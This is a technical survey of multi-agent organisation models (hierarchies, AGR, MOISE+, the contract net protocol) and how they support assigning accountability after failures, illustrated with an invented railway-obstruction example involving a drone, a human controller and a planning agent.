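# Organisation models and accountability in teams of humans and autonomous agents

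## What must be modelled before anyone can be held accountable

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in the same environment, each with some freedom to choose what it does. The agents may be people, machines or a mixture. An organisation model describes such a system by its roles, groups, relations and lines of authority, regardless of who fills the roles. Accountability ascription means deciding, after a failure, which agents must account for it and how much of it falls to each. This requires first knowing whose task failed, so Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, proposed joining organisation models to methods of accountability ascription.

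Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define the organisation of a multi-agent system as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern how it behaves. They say every such system has one, though it may be implicit and informal. In a control room with no organisation chart, people still defer to one another, and an investigator who arrives after an accident has to reconstruct that organisation from memories and logs. An organisation model records it in advance. *Modelling Dimensions for Agent Organizations* groups the possible contents of a model under structure (roles, groups and the relationships between them), functions (shared goals and the plans that break them down) and interaction (standard exchanges such as protocols). A role, such as line controller, is a position in a group, with its duties, permissions and requirements,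 and the person who fills it on a given shift is an agent.

### A drone, a controller and a planning agent

In this invented example, a drone watches a railway line for obstructions. A human controller and a software planning agent can each order a train to stop. The train stops only if the drone reports the obstruction and at least one of the other two gives the order. A duty manager has given the task of stopping the train to the controller and the drone, as a team. The planning agent could help, but nobody has given it that task. In both failures below, there is an obstruction on the line and the train does not stop.

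| Agent | Possible action | Holds the task? | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Report the obstruction | Yes, with the controller | No report | Reports |
| Controller | Order the train to stop | Yes, with the drone | No order | No order |
| Planning agent | Order the train to stop | No | No order | No order |

The duty manager made a task allocation, which is the assignment of a task to an agent or a team, whoever makes it. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) treats the allocation procedure as an input to any finding of accountability, because it fixes who should do what and by when, and because allocators differ in how far they check ability, workload and resources first. The same agent can be accountable under one allocation and not under another. If the duty manager had picked the drone and the planning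 agent, the controller would have had no task and would not have been accountable for staying silent.

In delegation, one agent, the delegator, gives another, the delegate, a task and some authority to carry it out. According to Yazdanpanah and colleagues, delegation does not necessarily transfer full accountability to the delegate, and it creates a new ground for accountability. Suppose, going beyond the facts above, that the controller had asked the planning agent to look after the line for an hour. The planning agent might then have to account for a breach of duty, and the controller for having delegated the task unsuitably.

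Shared control is a condition in which two or more agents influence the same action at the same time. In their 2022 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues take the term from Flemisch and colleagues' work on human-machine teams, and add the practical concern that agents in one system may come from different makers with different objectives. The controller and the planning agent come close to sharing control, since both can order the same train to stop at the same moment. Many teams move in and out of shared control. A machine may act alone for an hour and then under close human direction for ten minutes, which Jennings and colleagues named flexible autonomy. A description of that team cannot show who was in charge when the task failed unless it has some way to represent time.

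### Responsibility before and after the event

"The controller is responsible for the train" can mean that the controller has a duty to carry out, or that the controller is at fault for something that has already happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the duty with a parent who must care for a child and an employee who must do her job, and distinguishes it from fault after something has gone wrong. Philosophers who write about moral responsibility often leave duties out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explicitly does, but someone who both designs a team and investigates its failures has to consider duties as well as fault.

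Forward-looking responsibility means having to see to a task in the future. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called it role responsibility. Yazdanpanah and colleagues explain it with a picnic for which Alice is responsible for the transport and Bob for the food. They have these responsibilities before either of them has done anything. If Alice is an autonomous vehicle, the planner has to make sure that it can manage the journey in the expected conditions and with the other agents around it. If the food never arrives, people will ask whether Bob could have brought it and whether he knew that he was supposed to. These are questions about backward-looking responsibility.

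In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar model the interaction of agents as a game. They formally define forward responsibility over all possible plays of the game and backward responsibility along the play that took place.

Forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility also depend on different abilities. In *Different Forms of Responsibility*, Yazdanpanah and colleagues imagine two driverless vehicles at a crossing, where each can go forward or stop. Neither can ensure alone that both cross safely, because it does not control the other. Together they can, by going one after the other, so the pair has forward-looking responsibility for the safe crossing. If they crash, each is individually responsible in the backward-looking sense, because it could have prevented the crash by stopping. An investigator therefore needs to know what each agent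 could have prevented as well as what it could have achieved, and a list of capabilities drawn up for planning may include only what each can achieve.

### Cause, blame, accountability, liability, answerability

Causal responsibility requires that an agent's act or omission brought the outcome about. A simple test is whether the outcome would have been different without it, but this test fails easily in teams. Yazdanpanah and colleagues retell an old puzzle in which one enemy poisons a traveller's water canteen, another enemy empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. The traveller would still have died if either enemy had not acted, so by this test neither is responsible, although together they plainly are.

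Failure A has the same structure. If only one of the three agents had acted, the train would still have run on, so the test identifies nobody. In failure B the test identifies too many, because an order from either the controller or the planning agent would have stopped the train, even though nobody had asked the planning agent to do anything.

A responsibility void is a case in which a group is responsible but its members' shares are unclear. Writers also use the term "responsibility gap", but inconsistently. The 2022 paper, for example, calls voids both "voids" and "gaps". It helps to keep "gap" for cases in which no human meets the conditions for being responsible. Porter, Ryan and colleagues discuss gaps in connection with autonomous systems that can harm people directly, without human input.

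Some researchers ask whether an agent could have avoided an outcome, rather than whether it caused the outcome. *Different Forms of Responsibility* uses this as its basic notion and calls it strategic responsibility. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lesperance distinguish causal from strategic responsibility and also study the two in combination.

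To assign blame, a model must also represent what each agent knew. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a child playing with a pistol kills her father. She caused the death, but she may not have known what a pistol can do. Similarly, if the red vehicle at the crossing cannot judge the blue one's speed, it is responsible but not necessarily blameworthy. Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude, however, that both vehicles are blameworthy. In their detailed model of the crossing, there are situations that each vehicle cannot tell apart, but stopping would have avoided the crash in all of them. Much the same reasoning applies to a controller who cannot tell a genuine report from a faulty one, provided that stopping the train is safe either way.

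A group can know that a plan would work in different ways. Every member may know it and know that the others do too, every member may know it without being sure that the others do, or each member may know only part of what is needed, so that they would see the answer only if they talked to each other. On this view, whether to blame a team in the last case depends on whether its members could communicate, which is easier to assume of vehicles from one manufacturer than of a mixed group.

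Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, understand accountability as responsibility for a task that the team received and could have carried out, but did not deliver. This report uses "accountability" in that sense from here on. In failure B, either the controller or the planning agent could have stopped the train, but only the controller can be accountable, because only the controller had the task. Other authors use the word without reference to tasks. Mu and Najib (2026), for instance, measure an agent's accountability for the outcome of the strategies that all the agents follow.

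It is unclear how an agent's knowledge should affect its accountability. The summary table in *Different Forms of Responsibility* lists knowledge among the conditions of accountability, but the formal treatment by Yazdanpanah and colleagues assumes that every agent has perfect information, which rules out problems that arise in a real control room. If the drone's report never reached the controller's screen, was the controller "able" to stop the train? On a purely physical reading, yes, because the controller could have given the order, but that seems harsh.

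Liability also depends on a norm. An agent is liable if it violated a rule that carries a sanction, such as a speed limit. *Different Forms of Responsibility*, which uses the term sanctionability, also requires that the agent could have complied. Liability is hard to apply in teams that include machines because artificial agents have no legal position, as van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*. They infer that humans should be accountable for what such agents do and so must be able to exercise control. Yazdanpanah and colleagues deny that they want to make artefacts liable, but they also find it reasonable that any agent with some autonomy should take some liability when control was shared. These two statements are consistent only if the makers, designers and operators take the machine's share, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues do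 say that a judge would have to consider those people.

Calling a drone accountable is mostly useful for diagnosis. *Task-Oriented Accountability in Autonomous Systems*, a one-page abstract by Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), suggests using degrees of accountability to trace a failure back to components and to decide which faulty ones to fix first.

Answerability, finally, is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, which many authors call "accountability". Even a controller who turns out to have done nothing wrong may owe an inquiry a full account of the night.

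### The proposal

Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) had already made the proposal more briefly in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. They want to solve the coordination problem of how to give tasks to agents that can deliver them and are accountable for doing so. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2020), in *Task Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, had asked for a similar pairing of a procedure for allocating tasks with a mechanism for determining who is responsible for tasks that agents dismiss.

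The 2022 paper calls for designers to be able to give a strong assurance that, at every point of operation, it is possible to determine who must account for a failure. One suggested route is co-active design, a method by Johnson and colleagues that enables team members to monitor one another, take over tasks, give warnings and directions, and predict what the others will do. The other is to take multi-agent organisation models and develop accountability methods expressive enough to reason about task coordination, delegation and shared control. The 2021 wording adds that the methods should handle the switch between full machine autonomy and close human involvement. The 2022 paper covers this second route in two sentences and provides no model, which is reasonable for what it calls a research agenda.

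In those two sentences, the 2022 paper cites four works as organisation models. Horling and Lesser's survey clearly fits that description, as does the minimal model of agents, groups and roles that Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003) present in *From Agents to Organizations*. The other two fit it less clearly. In *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, van der Waa and colleagues (2020) describe task-allocation patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how a team divides moral decisions between humans and machines as conditions change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a philosophical account of meaningful human control, the requirement that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands them.

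An investigator could use both, but neither describes roles and authority, so nobody can adopt the proposal just by choosing one of four finished formalisms. The organisation models themselves also have a gap. Ferber and colleagues assume nothing, on principle, about the cognitive capabilities of agents. That suits a designer who has to admit machines of unknown design, but it leaves no obvious place to record what an agent knew, which is necessary for assigning blame.

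### Six questions for a model

Under the proposal, an investigator has six questions to answer about a failed task. Some can be answered from a plan drawn up in advance, but those about knowledge and control also require a record of what happened.

- Who held the task? In the example the controller and the drone held it together, and the planning agent did not.
- Who passed it on? The duty manager allocated it, and nobody delegated it any further. Had someone done so, the choice of delegate would need examining too.
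- Who could act? No agent could stop the train alone from the outset. The drone and the controller could do it together, and so could the drone and the planning agent. Once the drone has reported, as in failure B, either of the others can do it with a single order.
- Who knew what? The facts of the example leave this open. In failure A the drone may have missed the obstruction, or detected it and sent nothing. In failure B the report may or may not have reached the controller and the planning agent.
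- Who was in control, and when? The controller and the planning agent could both give the order, and no rule determined which of them should go first. Each might have been waiting for the other.
- Who must explain? The controller can answer to the duty manager. The drone can at most leave a log, which some person will have to interpret, and the duty manager may have to explain why a task that needs two agents had no backup when a third was available.

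## Choosing how the team is organised

In the railway example, a duty manager hands out tasks and other agents carry them out, which is one of many ways to organise a team. Horling and Lesser describe nine that researchers have used repeatedly, none of which suits every situation. They compare how well each gets work done but do not discuss accountability, so everything below about what an investigator could trace in these structures is an inference from how information and authority flow.

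| Structure | Information and authority | Good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Data goes up a tree and orders come down | Large tasks that split into parts | The top agent fails or becomes a bottleneck; tall trees are slow |
| Holarchy | Units sit inside larger units, take requests from them and decide how to do the work | Self-contained units with their own expertise | Outsiders cannot predict performance well |
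| Coalition | Usually flat, sometimes with one agent representing the group; disbands afterwards | Short jobs that need pooled strength | Forming the group may cost more than it gains |
| Team | Members share a goal, communicate as the task requires and may change roles | Tasks that need several agents' abilities, under uncertain conditions | Members spend a lot of effort on communication |
| Congregation | Flat and long-lived; members deal with one another and not with other congregations | Finding suitable partners quickly | The best partner may be outside |
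| Society | Newcomers may join; common rules, sometimes with sanctions, guide behaviour | Letting agents of different designs coexist | The rules grow complex, and agents need extra abilities to follow them |
| Federation | Members cede some authority to an intermediary, which handles all outside contact | Connecting agents that have no common language | The intermediary becomes a bottleneck |
| Market | Agents bid, and a seller or auctioneer picks the winner | Allocating scarce resources | Bidders collude; working out bids and winners can be hard |
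| Matrix organisation | Several managers direct the same agent | Sharing a scarce skill | Managers make conflicting demands |

### Hierarchies and holarchies

In a strict hierarchy, an agent communicates only with its superior and its subordinates. Its orders can therefore come only from its superior, so investigators can trace an order upwards one level at a time. How far up they must go depends on the kind of hierarchy. In what Fox called a simple hierarchy, the agent at the top makes all the decisions. In a uniform hierarchy, each level makes the decisions it has the information and authority to make and passes the rest up, so the top agent may never have heard of the decision that caused the problem.

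Agents in the middle of a hierarchy often summarise data before they send it up, because the top agent could not process all of it, and a necessary detail can be lost. To find where that happened, an investigator would have to compare what each level received with what it sent. Horling and Lesser describe work by Yadgar and colleagues on hierarchies that combined data from thousands of sensors. Tall hierarchies greatly reduced the load on each agent, but short ones gave more accurate results because the data was merged fewer times. A short hierarchy should also be easier to investigate, because there are fewer levels to check.

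This structure is most vulnerable at the top. If the top agent fails, the whole structure may stop working. A replacement does not recover the information its predecessor had gathered, and some of the evidence may be lost. Whoever was at the top also risks being blamed simply because every reporting line ends there, even if a lower level filtered out a warning.

A holarchy consists of holons, Arthur Koestler's word for things that are both wholes and parts of something larger. A company department is one example. The rest of the company asks it for something, and the department works out how to provide it. This is convenient because whoever makes the request does not need to know who will do what. After a failure, however, an outside investigator knows what the holon agreed to deliver and what it delivered, but cannot see which member went wrong. Unless the holon keeps its own records and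 lets someone read them, the result is a responsibility void. A drone that its maker supplies as a sealed product, with its own detection and planning software, would be a holon of this kind to the duty manager.

### Teams and coalitions

In the survey's definition, members of a team put the team's goal ahead of their individual gains. Some systems give each member an explicit representation of the shared goal and the plan for reaching it. Jennings did this for software agents that diagnosed faults in an electricity transport system. The agents had previously wasted effort and failed to pass on useful findings. Tambe's STEAM, an architecture for agent teams, goes further by requiring an agent to announce its intention and wait until everyone involved has committed before starting a team task. A member that later finds the task finished, impossible or irrelevant has to tell the others before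 acting on the discovery.

If someone saved those messages, an investigator would know who had committed to what, and when. But people in a control room are unlikely to exchange formal commitments, and the main drawback of teams is already the extra communication they require.

STEAM also lets a designer use "and" and "or" to state which combination of roles a task needs. To stop the train, the team needs the drone and either the controller or the planning agent. Software that monitored this condition could raise an alarm as soon as the drone stopped working. But the condition covers only who is needed for the task. The planning agent appears in it without being allocated the task, so someone must record the allocation separately.

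A coalition forms for a particular purpose and dissolves when it has served that purpose or too many members have left. An investigator who arrives a week later may find only former members and perhaps the agent that represented them. Agents can belong to several coalitions at once, so a list of members is of little use without dates. In accountability methods, "coalition" has a broader meaning and covers any set of agents considered for what they can bring about together. In that sense the drone and the planning agent are a coalition, even though they never agreed to anything.

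### Two superiors, and the remaining structures

Suppose the drone took orders from the duty manager and a survey office that wanted photographs of the embankments. If it was photographing an embankment when the obstruction appeared, there is not much point in asking whether it followed orders, because it followed one manager's and neglected the other's. An agent in a matrix organisation needs a way to rank its commitments and enough autonomy to settle conflicts, or else a way to pass them up to someone who can. The survey describes a sensor network that used all of these. Its sensors gave tracking a known target priority over scanning for new ones, took turns between competing demands, and left the tracking managers to negotiate once those managers knew of a conflict.

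An investigator would ask which ranking applied at the time and whether each manager knew about the other's demands. If there was no ranking, I would look first at whoever assigned the drone to two managers.

The other structures leave different evidence for an investigator. In a federation, an intermediary handles requests to and from the group, so an investigator can start with its log, unless the intermediary only introduces partners and then withdraws. In a market, bids and prices can explain why an agent got a task, though a winning bid doesn't prove that the agent was fit for it. In a society, an investigator can judge conduct against common rules, and some designs add institutions that verify agents' contracts. Membership of a congregation shows little more than which agents could easily have found each other.

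### How a hierarchy grows out of contracts

A team can distribute tasks by negotiation, without drawing up a hierarchy in advance. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network, called nodes, can do this. The node that gives out a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. Horling and Lesser instead use "contractor" for the node that gives out the task. Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic.

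1. The manager announces the task. Its message contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information it wants in a bid, and a deadline. Node 25, which can process signals but has no sensors, asks for bids from nodes with sensors in its area.
2. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and bid on one that suits them. In this example they prefer the nearest manager. Node 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors.
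3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract. Node 25 wants a good spread of locations and sensor types, and tells node 42 to use two of its three sensors.
4. The contractor does the work and sends interim or final reports. The manager monitors progress and can terminate the contract.
5. A contractor may split its task and announce the parts to other nodes. It is then the manager of those subcontracts, and the same steps begin again.

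Each award connects a manager to a contractor. As contractors award subcontracts, the connections form a tree that follows how the task is divided and applies only to that task. A node can be a manager under one contract and a contractor under another at the same time. The network therefore has no permanent chain of command, and an investigator has to ask who was in charge of a particular contract. Horling and Lesser also point out that the protocol is short-sighted, because a manager may choose a bidder that another manager needs far more, even when the first manager has alternatives.

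The protocol makes failures much easier to trace. A contractor's record of a task names the manager, the recipients of reports and any subcontractors, so an investigator can move up or down the tree from any surviving record. The announcement contains the manager's conditions and the bid contains the abilities the bidder claimed, which are useful evidence of whether the manager chose sensibly.

Smith's design also has gaps. Smith chose not to register contracts centrally, and nodes eventually delete the records of finished ones. Bids are binding, and a node that wins several contracts at once handles them in order of arrival, so an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. A node normally gives no reason for not bidding, but the manager can ask nodes to reply immediately if they are busy, ineligible or rank other work higher. Such a reply would help an investigator find out why an agent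 that could have helped did not.

Suppose the controller had won the task of stopping the train and subcontracted the watching to the drone. Smith makes a manager responsible for monitoring the task it gives out, so in failure A the controller should have noticed that the drone was silent. Under the duty manager's joint allocation, it is less clear who should have noticed. Responsibility can also get lost in longer chains of awards.

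### Measured effects on success and errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how structure affects the performance of agents built on language models. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, including financial analysis, software engineering and planning in Minecraft. They kept prompts, tools and the total reasoning budget the same across structures.

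The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. Decentralised agents debated with one another. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, an agent that divided the work and checked the results. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents.

| Structure | Success, all benchmarks | Success, Minecraft planning | Coordination failures | Reasoning turns |
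|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 56.8% | None possible | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.0% | 0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 33.2% | 3.2% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 28.2% | 1.8% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 34.6% | 12.4% | 44.3 |

Overall success rates are similar for all but the independent teams, but the differences on individual tasks are large. In financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time against 34.9% for a single agent, because different agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations in parallel. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before, and a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. Centralised teams gave separate agents the unnecessary jobs of researching the recipe and checking the inventory, and used up their budget on messages.

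Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced, not of the increase in wrong answers. The paper reports that teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, and that the amplification factor did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other measures.

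The coordination failures matter more for accountability because they include misread messages and conflicts over who had which task. They were most common in hybrid teams, which suggests that adding direct links to a hierarchy without clear rules could make failures more frequent and harder to attribute. However, the experiment had no human team members, and newer models outperform the ones it used. Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, so teams of stronger models may gain even less.

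Evidence on the effect of a manager is mixed. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that flat teams of language-model agents consistently outperformed hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks, particularly those with several steps. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied the balance between central and local control and found that no setting was best across all domains.

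*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) tested the effect of the manager's authority by comparing hierarchical and flat teams that differed in a single authority link. Both got nearly all the checkable specifications right, and their reports were the same length, but the hierarchical teams' reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Their first drafts had been no different from the flat teams' reports, so the hedging was added when the manager sent work back. This could be a problem in a control room, where "there may be something on the line" is harder to act on than "there is a tree on the line". After an accident, the vaguer wording also makes it harder to tell whether the author gave a warning.

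### A small team under a manager

A small team under the duty manager is a reasonable choice for the railway. Horling and Lesser note that much of the research on teams similarly adds a loose hierarchy once the team has formed. The existing allocation can stay, with the planning agent also under the duty manager.

The Minecraft results are a reason to keep the team small. Stopping the train is also a sequential task, because the order to stop depends on the report, although no agent here can do the whole task alone. The drone should report directly to the controller. Reports sent through the duty manager would arrive later, and one distracted person could block them.

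This model helps an investigator because every allocation comes from one identifiable person. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a related point about performance, that clear authority reduces indecision. But having the same manager does not settle whether the controller or the planning agent should act first, so the duty manager has to decide that and write it down.

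## Writing down agents, groups, roles and duties

A rule about who acts first helps an investigator only if someone wrote it down unambiguously. The Agent/Group/Role (AGR) model, which Ferber and colleagues presented in 2003, is one of the smallest notations for doing so. They were reacting to multi-agent systems in which any agent could contact any other. Each agent therefore had to check for itself whom it was dealing with, and a designer could not close off one part of the system from the rest.

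Ferber and colleagues distinguish an organisational structure, which persists when individuals come and go, from a concrete organisation, which consists of the agents that fill the structure at a given moment. On the railway, the structure includes the position of line controller, and the concrete organisation includes whoever is on shift tonight.

### Three principles and five axioms

The model follows three principles:

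1. A description of an organisation covers what agents should do and leaves open how they do it. It contains no code that an agent could run.
2. It does not mention beliefs, desires, intentions or goals. An ant colony is an organisation just as a company is.
3. It divides the system into groups. Members of a group can interact freely, and outsiders cannot see how the group works.

An agent is anything active that communicates and plays roles in groups. A role belongs to one group, and an agent has to request the role. Several agents may hold the same role, and one agent may hold several roles.

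Five axioms connect these notions. In the table, sends(x, y, m) means agent x sends message m to agent y, plays(x, r, g) means agent x plays role r in group g, GStruct(g, s) means group g is an instance of group structure s, and roleIn(r, s) means s defines role r.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| a | ∀x:Agent ∃g:Group member(x, g) | Every agent belongs to at least one group |
| b | ∀x,y:Agent ((∃m:Message sends(x, y, m)) ⇒ ∃g:Group (member(y, g) ∧ member(x, g))) | An agent can send messages only to agents that share a group with it |
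| c (as printed) | ∀x:Agent ∀g:Group ∃r:Role plays(x, r, g) | Every agent has at least one role in a group |
| d | ∀x:Agent ∀g:Group ∀r:Role (plays(x, r, g) ⇒ member(x, g)) | An agent belongs to any group in which it has a role |
| e | ∀x:Agent ∀g:Group ∀r:Role (plays(x, r, g) ⇒ ∃s:GroupStructure (GStruct(g, s) ∧ roleIn(r, s))) | An agent can play only roles that the group's structure defines |

Axiom (c) as printed contains a slip. It lacks the condition that the agent be a member of the group, so read literally it gives every agent a role in every group. By (d), every agent would then belong to every group, and any two agents would share one. Axiom (b) would no longer rule out a single message, and the groups would not divide anything. The intended axiom is almost certainly this:

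∀x:Agent ∀g:Group (member(x, g) ⇒ ∃r:Role plays(x, r, g))

In other words, every member of a group has a role in it. Together with (d), this means that being a member of a group is equivalent to having a role in it.

Axiom (b) also does not match the definition of a group. Under the definition, two agents can communicate if and only if they share a group, but (b) has only the "only if" half. For an investigator, (b) is the safer reading, because agents with no group in common could not have warned each other directly, but even where a shared group means the model permits a warning, the radio may still have been broken.

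### Linking roles and admitting newcomers

AGR has two kinds of constraint between roles. Under a correspondence constraint, an agent that plays one role automatically gets another. For example, the delegate of a small group may also be its representative in a larger one:

Role('delegate', GS1) → Role('representative', GS2)

A dependence constraint makes one role a condition of another. Only someone who is already a researcher in a laboratory can be its director:

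Role('director', 'Lab') requires Role('researcher', 'Lab')

Ferber and colleagues translate correspondence and dependence into logic as the same kind of implication, from playing one role to playing another. If an agent lacks the second role, correspondence supplies it, while dependence keeps the agent out of the first. This difference can matter after a failure, because someone who got a role automatically never asked for it and may not know about it.

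Neither constraint can forbid a combination of roles. Ferber and colleagues' example of reviewing conference papers shows why a designer might want to forbid one. A programme committee has a chair and members, a submission group has authors and someone who receives their papers, and each evaluation group has reviewers and a reviewing manager. Authors and reviewers need not share a group, so the verdict can go back through the committee without direct contact between them. But a committee member may also submit a paper, and neither constraint can stop that person from managing its review.

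Axiom (b) creates a difficulty for newcomers. An agent outside a group cannot ask the members for permission to join, because it cannot send them anything. Ferber and colleagues solve this with an entrance group, which works like an airlock:

1. The newcomer takes the role of candidate in the entrance group, which requires no authorisation.
2. It tells the gatekeeper, who also has a role there, which group it wants to join.
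3. The gatekeeper checks the candidate against the specification of that group and its roles.
4. If the candidate passes, it receives an authorisation and uses it to enter the group.

If a replacement drone joined the watch in this way and the gatekeeper kept a record, an investigator could see what the gatekeeper had checked before admitting it. A gatekeeper whose specification mentions fog should reject a drone that cannot see in it.

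### The railway in groups and roles

The railway example needs two groups. The drone, the controller and the planning agent form a watch group. The duty manager and the controller form a management group, in which the controller represents the watch group.

```
GStruct(watch, Watch)
plays(drone, observer, watch)
plays(controller, line-controller, watch)
plays(planning-agent, planner, watch)

GStruct(management, Management)
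plays(duty-manager, manager, management)
plays(controller, representative, management)

Role(line-controller, Watch) → Role(representative, Management)
```

The last line is a correspondence constraint, which requires whoever takes over as line controller at a change of shift to become the watch's representative too. Without this constraint, a relief controller could start work in the watch group and leave the duty manager with nobody to talk to.

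| Pair | Shared group | Could one warn the other directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone and controller | Watch | Yes |
| Drone and planning agent | Watch | Yes |
| Controller and planning agent | Watch | Yes |
| Duty manager and controller | Management | Yes |
| Duty manager and drone | None | No, only through the controller |
| Duty manager and planning agent | None | No, only through the controller |

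In failure A, the organisation allowed the drone to warn two colleagues, so something else must explain its silence. In failure B, the controller and the planning agent could have asked each other who would give the order. The duty manager could have heard about the obstruction only from the controller, so a manager who insists that nobody raised the alarm may be right even though the drone reported. If the controller had fallen ill, neither machine could have told the manager.

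The encoding also leaves unclear whether and how the drone received the task. The duty manager gave the task to the controller and the drone, but the manager and the drone share no group. Either the controller passed the instruction on, or someone configured the drone in advance. An investigator should find out which, because never receiving a task is different from receiving it and failing.

AGR describes only social relations, so it does not cover the train or the track. *AGRE* (Ferber, Michel and Baez, 2004) added physical areas, in which an agent acts through a body much as it acts in a group through a role. The drone would have a role in the watch group and a body in the airspace above the line.

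In AGRE, agents address messages to role names, which work like login names on a website, and never to the agent behind the name. A message log might therefore show that the line controller received a report at 2.10 a.m., but not who the line controller was at that time. To find out, an investigator needs a dated record of who held the role. The axioms contain no times, but the 2003 paper includes a diagram that plots when agents enter groups, take up roles and leave them.

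### What AGR leaves out

AGR has no tasks, obligations or authority. Ferber and colleagues describe a role in words as carrying obligations and responsibilities, and they adopt a definition of organisation that includes authority, but the axioms include none of these. They left norms and functions to later papers. In the encoding above, "manager" is just a label. If someone swapped the names of the two roles in the management group and changed the constraint to match, every axiom would still hold, but the controller would appear to be in charge.

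By design, AGR also has no place for what agents know, on which blame depends. Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, define blame for a task τ in terms of what agent i knows. Slightly simplified, their definition is:

Blame(i, τ) := Responsible(i, τ) ∧ Kᵢ Responsible(i, τ) ∧ CANᵢ(achieve τ)

The agent must have the task through its role, know that it has the task, and be able to carry it out. An agent that lacks the information it needs for its task remains responsible for it but is not to blame. Separating responsibility from blame in this way offers a way round the uncertainty in Yazdanpanah and colleagues' work about how knowledge affects accountability.

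In their explanation of the formula, Royakkers and colleagues write that an agent is also to blame if it could have known, but the formula covers only what the agent does know. A controller who never read the duty roster would escape blame under the formula, but probably not under the explanation.

Their account rests on three relations between roles: power, which governs who may delegate to whom, coordination, which concerns information, and control, which concerns monitoring. Grossi, Dignum and colleagues, in *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems*, had already argued that an organisation's structure has at least three such dimensions and not just one. AGR's communication rule covers some of the same ground as coordination, but it only permits messages, whereas coordination can create a duty to send them. An agent has to inform another if

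- their roles have a coordination link,
- it can check the fact in question, and
- the other agent cannot do its allocated task without knowing that fact.

If there is a coordination link, the drone must report to the controller. The link does not require it to report to the planning agent, because the planning agent has no task, although AGR would permit the message. If the drone in failure B reported only to the controller, that would explain the planning agent's silence, and the drone would have done nothing wrong.

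In this logic, informing an agent of something across a coordination link always makes the agent know it. This is a weakness, because the logic cannot represent a report that the drone sent but that never appeared on the controller's screen.

Ferber later gave more attention to what goes on inside an agent. The talk abstract *From AGR to MASQ* (Ferber, 2009) outlined a successor model for analysing a system along two axes, one from individual to collective and the other from interior to exterior.

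### Tasks and duties in MOISE+

MOISE+ adds the tasks, authority and duties that AGR lacks. Its forerunner, *Towards a Model of Multi-Agent Systems' Organization* (Hannoun, Boissier and colleagues, 1998), defined a role as a set of missions, each made up of goals, plans, actions and resources. A mission could contain only goals, leaving the agent free to choose its methods. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) separated the roles from the plans and connected them through a third part, so that a designer can change the plans without redesigning the roles.

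The structural part lists the roles, the groups, how many agents each role needs, and the directed links between roles. An acquaintance link lets one agent keep information about another, a communication link lets it send the other messages, and an authority link lets it control the other. Authority implies communication, and communication implies acquaintance. Roles can inherit links, so a football coach with authority over players also has authority over attackers.

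An agent cannot hold two roles together unless the designer has declared them compatible. This default would have prevented the conflict of interest in the conference example.

The links also bring out an inconsistency in the railway design. The planning agent is supposed to work under the duty manager, but in the AGR encoding the manager cannot send it a message. MOISE+ does not allow authority without communication. The designer can solve the problem with an authority link that runs between groups:

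link(manager, planner, aut)

In AGR, the designer would have to put the planning agent into a group with the manager. The forerunner could be more precise than either, because each of its links applied only to specified missions. For example, the manager could have had authority over the planning agent for stopping trains but not for drawing up timetables.

The functional part contains social schemes. A social scheme is a tree that breaks a goal down into subgoals, which agents pursue in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. It groups the goals into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission commits to all the goals in it. A scheme for the railway needs only three goals:

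```
g0: the train has stopped
g1: the drone has reported the obstruction
g2: someone has ordered the train to stop

Plan:      g0 = g1, g2     (first g1, then g2)
Missions:  m_start = {g0}   m_report = {g1}   m_stop = {g2}
```

The deontic part, which deals with duties and permissions, connects roles to missions. An entry obl(r, m, t) obliges whoever plays role r to commit to mission m during the periods t, and per(r, m, t) permits them to do so. If t is "Any", the entry applies at all times.

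```
per(manager, m_start, Any)
obl(observer, m_report, Any)
obl(line-controller, m_stop, Any)
per(planner, m_stop, Any)
```

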